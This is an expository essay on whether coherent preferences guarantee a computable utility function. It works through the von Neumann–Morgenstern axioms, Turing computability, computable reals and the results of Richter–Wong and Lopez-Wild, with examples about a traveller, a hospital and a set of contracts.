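# When Coherent Preferences Admit No Computable Utility Function

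## What do coherent preferences, utility functions and computability mean?

A utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might face, so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher number. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, philosophers to state what rational choice requires, and designers of AI systems to specify what a machine should pursue. All of them rely on representation theorems. By these theorems, an agent whose preferences obey certain consistency rules acts as if it were maximising some utility function, whether or not it thinks in terms of one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the most famous of these theorems in 1944.

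A proof that a function exists may not provide a method for computing its values. In 1936 Alan Turing defined precisely what step-by-step procedures can calculate and showed that no such procedure can answer certain well-defined questions. So a theorem might guarantee that an agent has a utility function even though no algorithm can compute it. Philosophers have paid little attention to this possibility. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild reports knowing of no systematic discussion of computability in the philosophical literature on decision theory.

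### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

A preference relation is a ranking of options. The notation x ⪯ y means that the agent ranks y at least as high as x. Strict preference, x ≺ y, means that x ⪯ y holds and y ⪯ x does not. Indifference, x ~ y, means that x ⪯ y and y ⪯ x both hold. Completeness requires that at least one of x ⪯ y and y ⪯ x holds for every pair of options, so the agent can compare any two. Transitivity requires that if x ⪯ y and y ⪯ z, then x ⪯ z.

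The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 represent this ranking, and so do −8, 0 and 100, because they are in the same order. Economists call a utility function ordinal when only the order of its values matters. For a finite set of options, an ordinal utility function exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive.

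The same holds for countable sets, whose members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. We can go down the list and give each option a fraction, placing it among the earlier fractions in the same position as the option has among the earlier options. A suitable fraction always exists because there is another fraction between any two. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on auctions, relies on a lemma of this kind and restricts bids to non-negative fractions partly for that reason.

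Completeness is the more contentious of the two conditions. It requires a rational person to be able to compare, for example, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If preferences are patterns of choice, completeness is satisfied automatically, because the agent will end up choosing something. If they are judgements about what is better, an agent may have no judgement on some pairs, and many philosophers see nothing irrational in that.

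### Gambles and expected utility

Ordinal utilities, which only rank options, are not enough for an agent who chooses between gambles by their average utility. Suppose one fair coin toss leads to options with utilities 2 and 4, and another to options with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first toss. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four options in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, which favours the second toss.

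Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained such numbers by adding gambles, which are probability distributions over outcomes, to the set of options. For gambles P and R, pP + (1 − p)R denotes the gamble that yields P with probability p and R otherwise. Besides completeness and transitivity, they required the ranking to satisfy two conditions.

1. Independence: for any gambles P, Q and R and any probability p above zero, P ⪯ Q holds exactly when pP + (1 − p)R ⪯ pQ + (1 − p)R holds.
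2. Continuity: if P ⪯ Q ⪯ R, then some probability p makes the agent indifferent between Q and the gamble pP + (1 − p)R.

Independence requires the agent to ignore whatever two gambles have in common when comparing them. If the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, she must also prefer "Bangkok on heads, Cardiff on tails" to "Amsterdam on heads, Cardiff on tails". Continuity rules out outcomes so bad, or so good, that any chance of them, however small, would outweigh everything else at stake. Many people object that no chance of death is worth ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

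(Textbooks often add a bookkeeping axiom. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists it as Reduction: the agent is indifferent between gambles that give the same prizes with the same overall probabilities, however many stages they have.)

The theorem, for a finite set of outcomes, is that a ranking of gambles satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

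P ⪯ Q if and only if EU(P) ≤ EU(Q), where EU(P) = P(x₁)u(x₁) + P(x₂)u(x₂) + … + P(xₖ)u(xₖ).

EU(P) is the expected utility of P, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The function u is also unique up to positive linear rescaling, meaning that the functions that represent the agent's preferences in this way are exactly those of the form au + b, where a and b are constants and a > 0.

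Continuity lets us put numbers on the ranking. We set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then find the probability p at which our traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a gamble that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. If p is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. If we had used 1 and 5 instead, u(Bangkok) would be 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Temperature works similarly. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so "twice as hot" means nothing, but the ratio of two temperature differences is the same on both scales.

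People violate independence fairly reliably. In a version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, one of a hundred tickets decides the prize. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. In the second choice, the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so people choose between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the 33 tickets. This switch violates independence because the change to the 66 tickets was the same for both options, and no utility function makes both choices maximise expected utility. Some take this as evidence of human irrationality and others as evidence against the axiom.

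"Coherent" has two meanings that are easily confused. In the first, an agent is coherent if its preferences obey the axioms, which is a property of the ranking. In the second, an agent is coherent if nobody could lead it through a series of trades to a sure loss. This also depends on how the agent acts on its ranking, such as whether it will swap things it ranks equally and whether it foresees later offers. Money-pump arguments try to show that coherence in the second sense requires coherence in the first, though philosophers dispute how much these arguments establish. The representation theorems use only the first sense, which is what "coherent" means here unless otherwise noted.

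### What algorithms can decide

Turing's model of an algorithm is a machine with finitely many internal states and an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. At every step, the current state and the symbol under the machine's head determine the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A two-state machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end needs two rules. In state one, it writes 0, moves right and goes to state two. In state two, it writes 1, moves right and goes to state one.

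Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, crude as it looks, can carry out any computation that any algorithm can. The model also sets no limit on memory or running time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry points out, this means that if no Turing machine can compute something, no computer that anyone could build will compute it.

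A yes-or-no question about a class of inputs is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. Whether a whole number is prime is decidable. A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm stops and confirms every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. The standard example is whether a given program ever stops on a given input, known as the halting problem. Running the program will confirm a yes, but a program that is still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one.

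No algorithm decides the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program halts on a given input. Suppose one did. We could then use it to write a program q that takes any program p as input and determines whether p halts when given its own text. If p does, q loops forever; otherwise, q stops. When run on its own text, q would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible, so no such algorithm exists. Hamkins and Nenu, in *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?* (2024), trace this argument to Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name "halting problem" to Martin Davis in 1958. Turing's paper contains neither, although he proved that an equivalent problem, whether a program ever prints a given symbol, is undecidable.

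If one algorithm could confirm every yes answer to a question and another could confirm every no, running the two side by side would decide the question. Halting is semi-decidable but not decidable, so no algorithm can confirm every case in which a program runs forever.

### Numbers known only by approximation

Utilities are real numbers, and a real number may have infinitely many digits, so an algorithm may never finish writing one down. By the usual definition, a real number x is therefore computable if some algorithm, given any natural number n, returns a fraction less than 2⁻ⁿ away from x. In *Computability and analysis*, Avigad and Brattka (2012) find a version of this idea in a paper that Émile Borel wrote around 1912.

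Turing first defined computable numbers by their digits, but then noticed a problem. Suppose a program adds 0.222… to 0.777… by reading their digits one at a time. The sum looks like 0.999…, but a larger digit later on could force a carry and push it above 1, while a smaller one could keep it below 1. As long as the 2s and 7s continue, the program can't tell whether the answer should begin with 0 or 1. Using approximations instead of digits avoids this problem, since 0.9999 and 1.0001 are both good approximations to 1. The two definitions pick out the same numbers, but no algorithm turns every program for approximations into a program for digits, even though a program for the digits exists in each case.

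Nearly all real numbers are uncomputable, because there are only countably many programs. To construct one, list all programs that take no input and let h be the sum of 4⁻ⁿ over every n for which the nth program halts. If the first program halts, h is at least 1/4; if it does not, h is at most 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/12. An approximation of h within 1/16 would therefore show whether the first program halts, and finer approximations would do the same for each later program in turn. Computing h would thus solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so h is uncomputable. In *Computing over the Reals*, Braverman and Cook (2008) build such a number from a different undecidable problem, whether an equation has solutions in whole numbers.

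Strict inequality between computable reals is semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm x < y whenever it is true, though no algorithm can always detect when it is false. The confirming algorithm computes both numbers to within 2⁻ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops once the approximation to y exceeds the approximation to x by more than 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. The errors are too small to account for that difference, so x must be less than y. If x < y, the algorithm eventually stops, because the errors shrink toward zero while the gap between x and y stays fixed. If x ≥ y, it runs forever.

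Equality is harder to test. Take any program p, and let x be 2⁻ᵏ if p halts at step k and 0 if p never halts. This x is computable even if nobody knows whether p halts, because an algorithm can approximate it to within 2⁻ⁿ by running p for n steps and returning 2⁻ᵏ if p has halted at step k and 0 otherwise. Since x = 0 exactly when p never halts, an algorithm that decided equality between computable reals would decide the halting problem. An algorithm that only confirmed true equalities would confirm every failure to halt, which is also impossible. Borel had recognized this informally, and the logician H. Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that equality is undecidable.

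### Why computable functions are continuous

An algorithm computes a function f on the real numbers if, for any x and n, it returns a fraction that differs from f(x) by less than 2⁻ⁿ, using approximations to x as accurate as it needs. For example, an algorithm can compute eˣ for x between −1 and 1 from an approximation to x with about four more binary digits of accuracy than the answer.

Every function that is computable in this sense is continuous, which means that small enough changes in x make only small changes in f(x). To find a fraction closer than 2⁻ⁿ to f(x), the algorithm uses only finitely many approximations to x, and each is off by less than the error allowed. Any number x′ close enough to x could therefore have supplied the same approximations, and the algorithm would return the same fraction for x′. That fraction is closer than 2⁻ⁿ to both f(x) and f(x′), so the two values differ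 by less than 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. Since n was arbitrary, f is continuous at x.

A salesman's bonus that jumps from nothing to $1,000 at exactly $50,000 of sales fails this test if sales can be any real number. When sales are exactly $50,000, no approximation of that figure is enough to determine whether the bonus is due. The bonus is easy to compute away from the threshold. A bonus that starts at zero at $50,000 and rises with further sales causes no difficulty, because both parts of the rule give zero at that point.

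The argument carries over to infinite sequences, such as the endless record of everything an agent does and observes. The machine reads an infinite input and writes an infinite output that it can never erase. What it has written after finitely many steps depends only on the input it has read so far, so all inputs that share that beginning give the same beginning of the output. Computable functions on such sequences are therefore continuous, and *A topological view on algebraic computation models* (2016) draws the same conclusion. For example, the function that gives 1 if a sequence of 0s and 1s contains a 1 and 0 otherwise is not computable. On the all-zero sequence, an algorithm would have to answer 0 after reading finitely many zeros, and would then be wrong about a sequence whose first 1 comes later. By contrast, the sum of the symbols weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is computable,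 because the first n symbols determine it to within 2⁻ⁿ.

Continuity is necessary for computability but not sufficient. For example, the function with the constant value h is continuous, but no algorithm computes it. Continuity in this sense also differs from the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which concerns trade-offs between probabilities rather than nearby outcomes.

Giving the algorithm the program that generates x, and not just approximations, does not avoid the restriction. Avigad and Brattka recount theorems from the 1950s showing that a function computable in this way is still continuous at every computable number. The model of Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale does avoid it, because its machines store real numbers exactly and compare them in a single step. The jumping bonus is then trivial to compute, but eˣ is no longer exactly computable. Braverman and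 Cook prefer the approximation model because actual computers can store only finite approximations.

### A ranking with no utility function

A hospital might rank treatment plans by the years of life they save, and consider money saved only to break exact ties. Such a ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. The ranking is complete and transitive, which is all that economists usually mean by "rational" preferences, as in *Rethinking Arrow--Debreu* (2025). But if both quantities can take any real value, the ranking has no utility function, computable or otherwise.

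Lecture notes from Columbia University give the classic proof. Suppose u were such a function. For every number of years a, the plan (a, 2) beats (a, 1), so there is a gap between u(a, 1) and u(a, 2). If b is greater than a, then (b, 1) beats (a, 2), so b's gap lies wholly above a's. Each gap contains a fraction, and since the gaps do not overlap, no two contain the same one. There would then have to be as many fractions as real numbers, which is impossible because the fractions are countable and the real numbers are not.

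The problem comes from the continuum of possible values for years, not from lexicographic ranking itself. If plans save whole numbers of years a and whole numbers of dollars m, the function u(a, m) = a + m/(m + 1) represents the hospital's ranking, and a pocket calculator can evaluate it. The economist Mandler shows that any preference can be written as a lexicographic ordering of suitable yes-or-no criteria.

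To act on the hospital's ranking over the real numbers, an agent must recognise exact equality, because the plan with more money wins if it has at least as many years as its rival but loses if it has even slightly fewer. Let x again be the number that is 2⁻ᵏ if program p halts at step k and 0 if p never halts, and compare the plan (x, 0) with the plan (0, 1). The hospital prefers the second plan exactly when x = 0, that is, when p runs forever. No algorithm can make all such comparisons, so the ranking itself is uncomputable here, whether or not it has a utility function.

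Suppose the hospital extends its ranking to gambles by comparing average years saved, using average money only to break ties. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but they violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Since (0, 1) ranks between (0, 0) and (1, 0), continuity requires some probability p at which the hospital is indifferent between (0, 1) and a gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability p and (0, 0) otherwise. No such p exists, because the hospital prefers the gamble whenever p is above zero and prefers (0, 1) when p is zero.

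### Three questions about a utility function

Does a utility function exist? For the hospital with real-valued quantities the answer is no, and nothing about algorithms went into the proof.

We ask whether at least one of the utility functions representing an agent's preferences is computable, because adding h to a computable utility function makes it uncomputable without changing any preference. Sometimes all of them are uncomputable. Suppose our traveller satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble that gives Cardiff with probability h and Amsterdam otherwise. On any scale, Bangkok's utility is then a fraction h of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If the three utilities were computable, we could compute h by subtracting and dividing, but h is uncomputable. So an agent can have coherent preferences over just three cities and the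 gambles between them, yet have no computable expected-utility function.

Another question is whether an algorithm can find a utility function from the preferences. Lopez-Wild motivates this with a scientist who wants to predict someone's choices by calculating expected utilities. The scientist needs the function itself, and a proof that one exists does not supply it. Even a proof that a computable one exists might not. The same problem arises with computable numbers, since each has a program for its digits but no general method extracts that program from approximations.

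A utility can also be uncomputable and yet be found from the preferences. The traveller's utility for Bangkok is uncomputable, but a scientist who could put any question to her could offer her Bangkok against an even chance of Cardiff, then against a quarter or three-quarters chance depending on her answer, and keep halving the range. Each answer adds a binary digit of accuracy. The procedure is an ordinary algorithm, but no algorithm could supply her answers. Lopez-Wild's computable version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that if an agent's ranking of gambles is itself computable in a suitable sense, the agent has a computable utility function that can be found from the preferences.

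## When does a computable ranking guarantee a computable utility function?

Without gambles, a utility function only has to put the options in the right order, so a computable one is easier to get. When the options are on a numbered list and an agent's ranking of them is complete and transitive, a computable utility function exists if some algorithm can confirm every strict preference, even if it can't confirm ties. A similar result holds for bundles of goods in real-valued quantities, but the proof is harder.

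### Inserting options one at a time

Suppose first that an algorithm can decide, for any two options on the list, which ranks higher or whether they tie. An algorithm can then give each option a fraction in list order, as before. The first option gets 0, and each later option gets its number by one of four rules.

1. If it ties with an earlier option, it gets the same number.
2. If it ranks above every earlier option, it gets the largest number so far plus 1.
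3. If it ranks below every earlier option, it gets the smallest number so far minus 1.
4. Otherwise, it gets the number midway between those of its nearest neighbours above and below.

Say our traveller's list is Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok, Delhi, Edinburgh. She ranks Amsterdam lowest, then Bangkok and Edinburgh tied, then Delhi, then Cardiff. Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1. Bangkok falls between them, so it gets 1/2. Delhi falls between Bangkok and Cardiff, so it gets 3/4. Edinburgh ties with Bangkok, so it also gets 1/2. If she later adds a city she likes less than Amsterdam, it gets −1.

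Because these rules never revise a number, the function is computable even on an infinite list. Finding the utility of the hundredth option takes at most 4,950 comparisons among the first hundred, and later options can't change the answer. Course notes from Whitman College use the same insertion argument to show that every countable ranking without ties has the same structure as some set of fractions.

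The idea goes back to Georg Cantor, who proved that any two countable orders have the same structure if neither has a highest or lowest element and both have a further element between any two. Kirst (2022), in *Computational Back-and-Forth Arguments in Constructive Type Theory*, verified this theorem with the proof-checking program Coq and distinguished the usual reading, which only requires the orders to be countable, from a computational one. In the computational reading, if algorithms can list the elements of each order, recognise when two are equal and decide which comes first, then the matching between the orders is computable.

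The hospital that ranks plans by whole years of life saved, and then by whole dollars, meets these conditions. Its plans can be listed as (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 2), and so on, and a program can compare any two. Insertion therefore produces a computable utility function without needing the formula a + m/(m + 1).

### When algorithms can confirm preferences but not ties

In an infinite list of contracts, contract 0 pays one dollar. For n ≥ 1, contract n pays one dollar if the nth program never halts, and 1 − 2⁻ᵏ dollars if it halts at step k. An agent who always prefers more money has a complete and transitive ranking of these contracts. The payment itself is a computable utility function, since running the nth program long enough approximates it to any desired accuracy. But insertion fails because, before assigning contract n a number, it has to determine whether the contract ties with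 contract 0, and therefore whether the nth program runs forever.

Strict preference between contracts is semi-decidable, like strict inequality between computable reals. An algorithm can therefore rule out a tie by confirming a strict preference in either direction, but it cannot always confirm that two contracts are tied. Computability theorists call this kind of tie relation a negative equivalence, the subject of Kasymov and Morozov's *Definability of linear orders over negative equivalences*. Lopez-Wild's definition of computable preferences over gambles has the same asymmetry.

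If no two options tie, the ranking is decidable. For any two options x and y, a search for x ≺ y and a search for y ≺ x can run in parallel, and exactly one of them will stop. *Generically Computable Linear Orderings* (2024) uses this argument to prove a lemma.

A common formula for utility functions also fails on the contracts. It gives each option x the sum of 4⁻ⁿ over every n for which the nth option ranks below x. If the ranking is decidable, this sum is computable, because comparing x with the first n options fixes it to within 4⁻ⁿ. But the contracts that rank below contract 0 are exactly those whose programs halt, so contract 0 would get the utility h, the uncomputable number constructed earlier. The version in *Ordinal measurement*, a set of online notes, also fails because it begins by listing the classes of tied options, which no algorithm can do for the contracts.

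### Sorting options into a lower and an upper set

Another construction works for every numbered list if the ranking is complete and transitive and strict preference is semi-decidable. It builds the utility function from functions that take only the values 0 and 1.

Start with any pair a ≺ b that the algorithm has confirmed. Put a in a lower set and b in an upper set, then go down the list and add each remaining option x to one of the two sets. To place x, run two searches side by side:

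- If the algorithm confirms that x ranks strictly above everything now in the lower set, x joins the upper set.
- If it confirms that x ranks strictly below everything now in the upper set, x joins the lower set.

When both searches would succeed, the one that finishes first determines the result. Either way, every lower option stays strictly below every upper one.

To see that at least one search succeeds, let p be a highest-ranked option in the lower set and q a lowest-ranked option in the upper set, so that p ≺ q. The algorithm does not need to identify p or q. If p ≺ x, then x ranks above the whole lower set. Otherwise, completeness gives x ⪯ p. Since p ≺ q, transitivity then gives x ≺ q, so x ranks below the whole upper set.

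The proof uses completeness only here. If the agent has no view on how x compares with p or with q, both searches run forever and the algorithm never gets past x. Some incomplete rankings have no computable utility function, even though their strict preference is semi-decidable.

The proof relies on a property that *On Generalized Ordered Sets* (2018) calls cotransitivity: if p ≺ q, then for every x, either p ≺ x or x ≺ q. Constructive mathematicians, who don't assume that every statement is either true or false, can prove cotransitivity for the real numbers, but they can't prove that two real numbers are always either equal or in a definite order. Cotransitivity is much easier because, for example, approximating a number x to within 1/4 is enough to establish either that x is above 0 or that x is below 1, while no degree of accuracy is always enough to determine whether x equals 1/2.

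In the traveller's case, take Amsterdam ≺ Cardiff as the starting pair. Bangkok ranks strictly between the two, so it could join either set. Suppose the algorithm confirms Bangkok ≺ Cardiff first and puts Bangkok in the lower set. Delhi could also join either set, and suppose it joins the upper one. Edinburgh ties with Bangkok, so it can only join the lower set. To join the upper set, it would have to rank strictly above Bangkok, and the search to confirm that never ends. The other search confirms that Edinburgh ranks below Cardiff and Delhi, so the algorithm puts Edinburgh in the lower set without ever establishing that it ties with Bangkok. No sorting can separate tied options, since everything in the lower set ranks strictly below everything in the upper set.

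Each sorting gives a function f, with f(x) = 0 if x is in the lower set and f(x) = 1 if it is in the upper set. An algorithm can compute f(x) by running the sorting until it reaches x. If x ⪯ y, then f(x) ≤ f(y), because otherwise y would be in the lower set and x in the upper, which would mean y ≺ x.

Now run the confirming algorithm on all pairs of options in parallel, and list the strict preferences as it finds them: a₁ ≺ b₁, a₂ ≺ b₂ and so on. Let f₁, f₂, … be the functions from the corresponding sortings, and define

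u(x) = f₁(x)/2 + f₂(x)/4 + f₃(x)/8 + …

This u is computable, since the first n terms determine it to within 2⁻ⁿ. If x and y tie, all their terms agree and u(x) = u(y). If x ≺ y, no term is larger for x than for y. The pair also appears on the list at some position i, where fᵢ(x) = 0 and fᵢ(y) = 1. So u(y) exceeds u(x) by at least 2⁻ⁱ, and u represents the ranking.

(An agent who is indifferent between all options has no strict preferences to list. To cover this case with the same algorithm, add a blank entry to the list whenever a step of the search finds nothing new, and let the function for a blank entry be 0 everywhere.)

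Suppose the traveller's first three pairs are, in order, Amsterdam ≺ Cardiff (sorted as above), Amsterdam ≺ Bangkok and Delhi ≺ Cardiff. The first three terms add up to 0 for Amsterdam, 1/4 for Bangkok and Edinburgh, 3/4 for Delhi and 7/8 for Cardiff. Later pairs will raise some of these numbers but cannot change their order.

Conversely, if a ranking has a computable utility function, its strict preference is semi-decidable, because strict inequality between computable utilities is semi-decidable. So a complete and transitive ranking of a numbered list has a computable utility function exactly when its strict preference is semi-decidable.

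Sorting gives real numbers that an algorithm can only approximate, whereas insertion gives every option an exact fraction, and a program can tell whether two fractions are equal. No algorithm can do better for the contracts, because computing exact fractions as their utilities would let it decide which contracts tie, and hence which programs halt.

### Bundles of real quantities

Economists usually describe a consumer as choosing between bundles, such as 1.5 kilos of rice with 0.7 litres of oil. In *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, Richter and Wong (1996) study bundles of any fixed number of goods, where each quantity is a non-negative computable real number. The agent receives a bundle as a code, a whole number standing for programs that approximate the quantities to any requested accuracy. Richter and Wong call a strict preference computable if it is what this report calls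 semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm, given codes for any two bundles, confirms that the agent prefers the first whenever this is true. They also assume cotransitivity and that the agent never strictly prefers each of two bundles to the other, which together amount to a complete and transitive ranking.

In a 1999 paper in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics*, Richter and Wong showed that a strict preference over such bundles is computable if and only if some computable utility function represents it. As with lists, it is easy to compute the preference from the utility function. The other direction is harder because neither insertion nor sorting applies directly. Both need a list of all the options, and no algorithm can list all the computable real numbers. From any such list, we could compute a missing number by making it differ from the nth entry in about the nth digit, for every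 n. Sorting also uses functions that jump from 0 to 1, but a computable function cannot jump as bundles vary continuously.

The economist Gérard Debreu dealt with the continuum of bundles in the 1950s, though he wasn't considering algorithms. Lecture notes from Columbia University give a version of his proof that starts with a utility function on a countable set of bundles that come arbitrarily close to every other bundle, such as the bundles whose quantities are all fractions, and then extends it to the rest. An algorithm can list the fractional bundles, but Cantor's method also requires a way to recognise ties. Richter and Wong point out that indifference is generally uncomputable, even for an agent who always prefers more. If rice is the only good, such an agent is indifferent between two bundles exactly when they contain the same amount, and equality of computable reals is undecidable.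 Ties can be undecidable among fractional bundles too. Suppose n kilos of rice have the same utility as the payment on contract n, and straight lines join these values. Then no algorithm can decide which whole numbers of kilos have the same utility as no rice.

Richter and Wong avoid the problem by choosing fractional bundles that do not tie. They list all pairs of fractional bundles a and b for which the algorithm confirms b ≺ a. For each pair in turn, they search for a fractional bundle v that lies strictly between b and a and ranks strictly above or strictly below every bundle chosen so far. The search involves only strict preferences, which the algorithm can confirm. The resulting sequence has no ties and contains a bundle strictly between any two bundles that the agent does not rank equally.

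For the search to succeed every time, there must be infinitely many levels of preference between b and a. It is enough to show that whenever y ≺ x, some bundle ranks strictly between them, because the same reasoning then applies to the smaller gaps. Suppose no bundle did. By cotransitivity, every bundle would be above y or below x, and by supposition none would be both. An algorithm could then tell which by running two searches and seeing which one stopped. It could use this test to repeatedly halve the line segment from x to y, replacing x with the midpoint if the midpoint is above y, and replacing y if it is below x. The segments shrink to a computable bundle z, which is either above y or below x. If z is above y, so are all bundles close enough to it, including some of the endpoints on y's side. Those endpoints are all below x, so some bundles lie strictly between y and x, contrary to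 the supposition. The case where z is below x works the same way.

With no ties left, the ranking of the chosen bundles is decidable, and Cantor's method can match the bundles to fractions between 0 and 1 while preserving their ranking. Richter and Wong use every such fraction. The back-and-forth method that Kirst formalised does this by alternating between finding a fraction for the next unmatched bundle and a bundle for the next unmatched fraction.

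To compute the utility of a bundle x, the algorithm compares it with more and more of the chosen bundles. Each one it confirms is above x gives an upper bound on u(x), and each one it confirms is below x gives a lower bound. It stops when the two bounds are close enough. At most one of the chosen bundles ties with x, and its comparison with x never finishes, but the algorithm doesn't need the result. If the tied bundle's fraction is 1/2, the algorithm will still eventually confirm that the bundle at 0.499 is below x and the bundle at 0.501 is above it.

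The proof deals separately with an agent who is indifferent between all bundles, for whom any constant utility function works. No algorithm can determine from every program that confirms an agent's preferences whether the agent is indifferent in this way. So the proof shows that a computable utility function exists, but does not give a single method for finding one from every such program.

### Where continuity comes from

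Debreu had to assume that preferences are continuous, meaning that if y ≺ x, then every bundle close enough to x is also preferred to every bundle close enough to y. Richter and Wong do not need this assumption, because computable preferences are continuous, just as computable functions are. Since their algorithm receives codes and not just approximations, they rely on a theorem that the logician Yiannis Moschovakis proved in 1964. They add that not every computable relation between bundles is continuous, so the result depends on the consistency conditions that make a relation a preference.

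Suppose an agent cares only about having at least one litre of water. Its ranking is complete and transitive, and a utility function with the values 0 and 1 represents it. But the ranking changes abruptly at one litre, as the salesman's bonus did at $50,000, so no algorithm can confirm that exactly one litre is better than none. By Richter and Wong's theorem, the agent has no computable utility function.

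The hospital's lexicographic ranking has no utility function over all real quantities. It does have one if plans can contain only computable quantities, because there are only countably many such plans. But no such function is computable, because confirming all the hospital's strict preferences would require confirming that quantities are exactly equal, which no algorithm can always do.

Continuity in Richter and Wong's model is somewhat weaker than economists usually assume. It holds at each computable bundle, but the closeness it requires can become arbitrarily strict even within a small region, because the model leaves out uncomputable quantities. This is one reason a computable utility function does not guarantee that the best affordable bundle is computable.

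### How the options reach the agent

In *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*, Richter and Wong explain their approach: "I can't use a number (price, quantity, etc.) if I can't compute it". Codes also let agents communicate any quantity as a single whole number, so they don't need a separate word for each of uncountably many amounts.

But this is a strong assumption about what the agent receives. A shopper who weighs rice on a scale gets readings rather than a program, and the true weight may not be a computable number, so the theorem does not directly cover that shopper. The confirming algorithm must answer correctly when both codes are genuine, but it does not have to detect bad codes, and no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary program really keeps producing better and better approximations. Other assumptions can give other results. *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's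 theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) had already presented a case where a computable version of Debreu's theorem fails.

How options are described matters even when there are only two. Our traveller prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, and if her tickets name the city, a program can assign Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1. Now suppose the nth ticket reads "Cardiff if the nth program halts, otherwise Amsterdam". Every ticket still leads to one of the two cities, and she still prefers Cardiff. But computing the utility of every ticket would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. An algorithm cannot even confirm all her strict preferences, because a ticket is worse than a sure trip to Cardiff exactly when its program runs forever.

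## Can a utility function be computed from choices between gambles?

When there are finitely many outcomes, a utility function can be computed from an agent's choices between gambles if the agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and an algorithm can confirm the strict ones. If there are infinitely many outcomes, the agent's ranking of gambles must also be continuous.

### Calibrating a utility

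The classical proof measures utilities by calibration, as we did when we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 and looked for the mixture that tied with Bangkok. Let M(p) be the gamble that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. Our traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and M(3/4), so Bangkok has utility 3/4. No other mixture ties with Bangkok, because independence implies that she prefers a higher chance of Cardiff.

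An obvious way to find this number is to keep halving the range. The traveller prefers Bangkok to M(1/2), so the utility lies between 1/2 and 1, and the next comparison is with M(3/4). That comparison is an exact tie. If the algorithm can confirm strict preferences but not ties, it searches forever for a preference in either direction, and the range stays at 1/2 to 1. It can't give up after a while either, because she might have a slight preference that takes a long time to confirm. (The scientist who measured the uncomputable utility h by halving did not have this problem. The traveller answered every question, and h never ties with a fraction.)

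To fix this, the algorithm runs two different searches in parallel, one to confirm that Bangkok is better than M(1/3) and the other to confirm that it is worse than M(2/3). Every number is above 1/3 or below 2/3, so at least one search stops. The algorithm discards the bottom third of the range if the first search succeeds, or the top third if the second does. It then repeats the process on the remaining range.

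With Bangkok at 3/4, the first round always leaves the range from 1/3 to 1. The next tests are at 5/9 and 7/9, and both searches would eventually succeed. If the test at 7/9 finishes first, the range becomes 1/3 to 7/9; otherwise it becomes 5/9 to 1. The ranges depend on which search is faster, but they always contain 3/4 and shrink towards it.

Each round keeps two thirds of the range, so 20 rounds leave about 0.0003 of it, while 20 halvings would leave about a millionth. Removing a third at a time takes 35 rounds, or 70 tests, to get that far, but every round eventually finishes. There is no general limit on how long a round takes, because a search may need any finite amount of time to confirm a preference.

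The algorithm can use any two cities as reference points once it has confirmed that the traveller ranks them unequally, even if they aren't the best and worst outcomes. Suppose she likes Florence more than Cardiff. Florence has a utility above 2 exactly when she prefers an even chance of Florence or Amsterdam to a sure trip to Cardiff. Similarly, a city she likes less than Amsterdam has a utility below −1 exactly when she ranks an even chance of that city or Cardiff below Amsterdam.

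If she is indifferent between all cities, the algorithm never finds such a pair. With finitely many outcomes, it can get around this by treating every utility as 0 until the search succeeds. If the search succeeds at step k, the algorithm calibrates as usual and then shrinks the whole scale until no utility exceeds 2⁻ᵏ in absolute value. To compute a utility to accuracy 2⁻ⁿ, it runs the search for n steps. If it has found no pair by then, 0 is accurate enough, whether or not a pair turns up later. The same program therefore works for every agent, including one with no strict preferences.

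### Infinitely many outcomes

Economists often let outcomes be any amount of money, and many of their gambles, such as those with normally distributed payoffs, spread probability over a continuum. Lopez-Wild published a computable version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for such cases in *Synthese* in 2025. The classical proof already uses calibration, but Lopez-Wild points out that it shows the right mixing probability exists by a continuity argument, without computing it.

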